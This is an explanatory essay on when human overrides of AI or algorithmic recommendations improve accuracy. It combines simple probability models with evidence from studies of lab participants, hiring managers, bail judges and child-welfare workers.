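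## When does overriding an AI improve the result?

Overriding an AI improves its results only if the overseer is right more often than the AI in the cases she overrides. She can override it only when they disagree, so she needs to know which of them is usually right when they do.

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The AI is right with probability a and the person with probability h, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. The AI alone is right with probability a(1 − h), and the person alone with probability h(1 − a). Therefore

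chance that the AI is right when they disagree = a(1 − h) ÷ [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

The table applies this to a person who is right 80% of the time.

| Accuracy of the AI | Only the AI is right | Only the person is right | Chance that the AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% of cases | 4% of cases | 83% |
| 40%, in a weak spot | 8% of cases | 48% of cases | 14% |

When a person and an AI disagree, a person with no other clues should follow whichever of them is more accurate on that kind of case. If there are only two options, the AI has a better than even chance of being right in a disagreement whenever it is more accurate than the person. Even a good judge would therefore get worse results by overriding a stronger AI, but would get better results by overriding it on the kinds of cases where it is less accurate than she is. With more than two options, both can be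 wrong when they disagree, but the same rule holds.

### What a known weak spot is worth

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 cases fall in the weak spot and the AI is 95% accurate on the rest. It gets 895 right overall. A person who always trusts herself gets 800. If she learns how accurate the AI is on average, she will follow it every time and get 895. If she also learns to recognise the weak spot and answers those cases herself, she will get 935.

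The gain from knowing about the weak spot is

gain = number of cases in the weak spot × (h − a)

which here is 100 × (0.8 − 0.4), or 40. In this example, an accurate belief about the AI's overall competence is worth more (95 cases) than knowledge of where it fails. But someone who already follows the AI can improve only by learning where it fails.

The formula also shows that overriding the AI where it is weak doesn't always help. If the person is right on only 30% of these cases, she will get 10 fewer right by answering them herself, even though the AI is wrong on most of them.

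### Shared mistakes

People and AI systems often find the same cases difficult, so their mistakes overlap. In the example with the 95% accurate AI, both would be wrong in 1% of cases if their mistakes were unrelated. If both are wrong in 3% of cases, only the AI is right in 17% and only the person is right in 2%. The AI is then right in 89% of disagreements, compared with 83% when mistakes are unrelated.

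The difference between those two shares is always a − h, so overlapping mistakes don't change whether she should follow the AI or her own judgment by default. They do reduce the share of cases in which she could correct an AI error, here from 4% to 2%.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measured how much human and AI errors overlap on questions about topics such as bias and deceptive alignment. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and an AI 65.3%. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78% of the time, compared with about 87% if their mistakes had been unrelated. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, lower than the 0.60 between two AI models, so a person was a more useful check on the AI than a second model would have been. But the researchers' methods for choosing between the answers did little better overall than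 the better of the two sources alone.

When people and AI make different mistakes, combining their answers instead of choosing one can also improve the result. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which combining the answers of people and AI models gave the most accurate results, because their errors partly cancelled out.

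### Information the AI lacks

The formula uses a person's average accuracy, but she may know that she is unusually well informed about a particular case. Suppose she is normally right 80% of the time, but has just seen a document that makes her 99% sure. If the AI hasn't seen the document and is 95% accurate on such cases, it will be right in 16% of their disagreements, so she should override it even though it is more accurate than she is on average.

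People can mistake an AI's answer for new information when it rests on evidence they already have. Suppose a car buyer has noticed low mileage, which suggests that the price is fair, and rust, which suggests that it isn't. An AI given only the mileage rates the price as fair. If the buyer treats this rating as independent support, she counts the mileage twice and may wrongly dismiss the rust.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person who counts the evidence she shares with an AI twice. Each piece of evidence is equally informative. If she gives the AI's advice full weight and already has 90% of its evidence, she does worse than she would alone unless the AI has at least 80% as much evidence as she has. Some distrust can help her, because it reduces the weight she gives to the shared evidence. But if the AI is much better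 informed than she is, the same distrust makes her give good advice too little weight.

In the used-car experiment, people treated overlapping evidence as confirmation. Some participants saw two separate verdicts from GPT-5.1, one based on the photographs and the other on the specifications. The AI's overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not these verdicts agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust the advice more. Yet Mishra and colleagues found that when the verdicts agreed, showing them reduced the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25% and raised the share of right advice they followed from 70.8% to 80%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made no difference.

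### Do people's overrides pay off?

On questions with two options, every override of a wrong output adds a right answer and every override of a right output removes one:

final accuracy = AI's accuracy + corrective overrides − harmful overrides

In the car experiment, this gives 75% + 9.7% − 20.8%, or about 64%, which is below the AI's own 75%. About 32% of the outputs people overrode were wrong. That is slightly better than the 25% expected from overriding at random, but overriding improves accuracy only when more than half of the overridden outputs are wrong.

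These participants were not car dealers, and they never learned whether their answers were right. With feedback, they might have discovered that their overrides were lowering their scores.

Kong and colleagues found a smaller loss in data from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two models from 2024. Participants working with GPT-4o reached 85.1% accuracy, while the model alone reached 88.4%. When they disagreed with the model, they followed it 70% of the time. A simulated rule decided which answer to use by comparing each person's stated confidence with the model's record on that question. It followed the model in 92% of disagreements and would have raised accuracy to 87.7%.

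With Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model, the same kind of rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the participants. Kong and colleagues suggest this is because people could read and judge the model's reasoning, whereas the rule used only two numbers. The result is a good reason not to replace human judgement with a formula whenever people seem to trust an AI too little. The rule also had the advantage of using data that real users lack on how often each model had answered that exact question correctly.

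### Evidence from many experiments

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The result of combining people with an AI depended strongly on which performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Cabrera, Perer and Hong's experiment on describing an AI's behaviour shows both patterns.

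| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI | At least one right, if mistakes are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

With the birds, people chose between their own answer and the AI's almost as well as possible, but with the reviews, they would have done better by following the AI every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI on it.

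Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. People who mostly keep their own answers will finish near their original accuracy, with some improvement from the AI's advice. They will therefore outperform the AI if they were more accurate than it to begin with, but may remain far behind it if they were less accurate. The difference doesn't prove that weaker performers are less able to spot errors.

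The researchers' latest update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few studies tested the AI by itself. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

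AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Both analyses also mix different measures of performance. Neither counts overrides, and a person can do worse than an AI by rejecting its correct answers, accepting its wrong ones or asking it poor questions.

Some people working with an AI more accurate than they are get better results than the AI alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that helped people check whether court cases met a list of legal requirements. The assistant was more accurate than unaided people on every requirement, but people using it were more accurate than the assistant alone on most of them. They caught most of its mistakes, and its correct recommendations helped them more than its wrong ones hurt. One likely reason is that a specific legal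 requirement is easier to check than whether a hotel review is sincere.

### Hiring managers and judges

People at work may have information that laboratory participants lack. A hiring manager, for instance, can interview an applicant, while an algorithm has only the applicant's questionnaire answers. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2017) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. An algorithm rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could override its ratings.

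Introducing the test made new workers stay about 25% longer. This mattered to the companies because half of the workers left within about three months, after several weeks of paid training. But managers who more often overrode the test's ratings hired people who left sooner. An override rate one standard deviation higher went with a 6–7% shorter stay.

Some managers may have had worse applicants, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the overrides were mistakes. The researchers therefore compared people hired against the ratings with higher-rated applicants whom the same managers passed over at first and hired later. The higher-rated applicants stayed about 12–14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers also had data on output per hour for some workers,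 and found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity.

The records don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant had declined the job would appear to have overridden the test. The pattern held when there were at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes it less likely that declined offers explain it.

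*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that judges' overrides were also mostly harmful. The judges saw an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or commit another crime, then decided whether to release the defendant before trial. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. This separates accuracy from leniency, much as d′ separates sensitivity from the threshold.

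Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers estimated this from similar defendants whom other judges had released. This is reasonable because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

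The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar in the records, so a judge's override rate is a poor guide to the quality of her overrides. In a survey, they put more emphasis on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm did not consider, while the less accurate judges put more emphasis on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a violent crime while on release. Both groups had information the algorithm lacked, but only the more accurate judges seem to have picked out the useful parts.

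Judges may also follow or reject a recommendation because of how the decision could affect them personally. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, for example by partly shielding her from blame if a released defendant commits a crime. If so, changing her beliefs about the algorithm's accuracy may not be enough to change her decisions.

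### Child-welfare workers and faulty scores

Overrides were more successful in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From 2016, an algorithm gave them a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault caused it to miscalculate some of its inputs, often by recording zeros where a family had a history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later worked out what the scores should have been.

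Workers investigated almost 60% of the reports for which they saw a score between 11 and 15 that should have been higher, but only about 30% of other reports with scores in that range. They could not have done this by distrusting every score equally. More than half of the families with scores that were too low went on to receive services after investigation, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had chosen well.

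Workers were less successful with false alarms. The highest-risk reports carried a flag that workers could override only with a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those that should not have been flagged.

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer two likely reasons for the workers' success. The workers could still see the correct records, so they had the information that the faulty scores left out. They had also learned to do the job before the algorithm was introduced. A worker who has always had the score may be less able to interpret the records without it.

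A randomised trial in another child-protection agency suggests that people can also improve on an algorithm that works properly. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report that giving teams of social workers access to risk scores reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%. The teams did not simply investigate more children with high scores. Their notes suggest that, with the scores, they were freer to discuss matters the algorithm did not cover, such as recent changes in a family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have alone, but they could not test this directly because leaving the decisions to an algorithm was neither legal nor practical. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, also found that access to risk scores reduced later reports of maltreatment when supervisors kept the final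 say.

These trials are strong evidence that professionals can make good use of a score. But they compare decisions made with a score to decisions made without one, so they can't show whether each override was right.

### When AI errors become rare

As an AI improves, a person needs stronger evidence to justify an override. Suppose 50% of an AI's wrong outputs and 10% of its right ones look suspicious to her, which gives her a d′ of about 1.3. The table shows what happens in 1,000 two-option cases if the AI improves and her skill stays the same.

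| AI's error rate | Suspicious outputs that are wrong | Suspicious outputs that are right | Chance that a suspicious output is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| 5% | 25 | 95 | 21% |
| 1% | 5 | 99 | 5% |

If she overrides every suspicious output, she gains 20 right answers with the weakest AI and loses 94 with the strongest. She notices errors equally well with both, but fewer of the outputs that look odd to her are wrong when the AI is stronger. When the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a warning sign justifies an override only if it is more than 99 times as common in wrong outputs as in right ones.

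Suspicion can still be a good reason to check. If the AI has a 5% error rate, she would find about one error in every five suspicious outputs she checked, which may be worth the effort. If she can't check, and missing an error does ten times as much harm as a needless override, she should override any output with more than a 9% chance of being wrong. That would include the suspicious outputs of the AI with a 5% error rate, but not those of the AI with a 1% error rate.

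People may be less likely to check an AI's output when its errors are rare, like the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's model who stop checking a good AI. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyses decisions in which people can gather more information after receiving advice. It proves that whenever some advice would make decisions worse, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers the quality of decisions and then raises it. This mathematical result doesn't show how often that happens.

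She will also find it harder to learn where the AI fails. With an error rate of 1%, there is a 37% chance that she will see no errors in 100 outputs. But overriding an accurate AI can still help on the kinds of cases where it is known to fail often. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, and 8 of them fall among 20 cases of a recognisable kind. It is right on only 60% of those 20, so someone who is right on 80% of them could reduce the total from 10 errors to 6 by answering them herself. An organisation that pools records from many users has a much better chance of finding this pattern, because one user would need to see about 1,000 cases to come across those eight errors.
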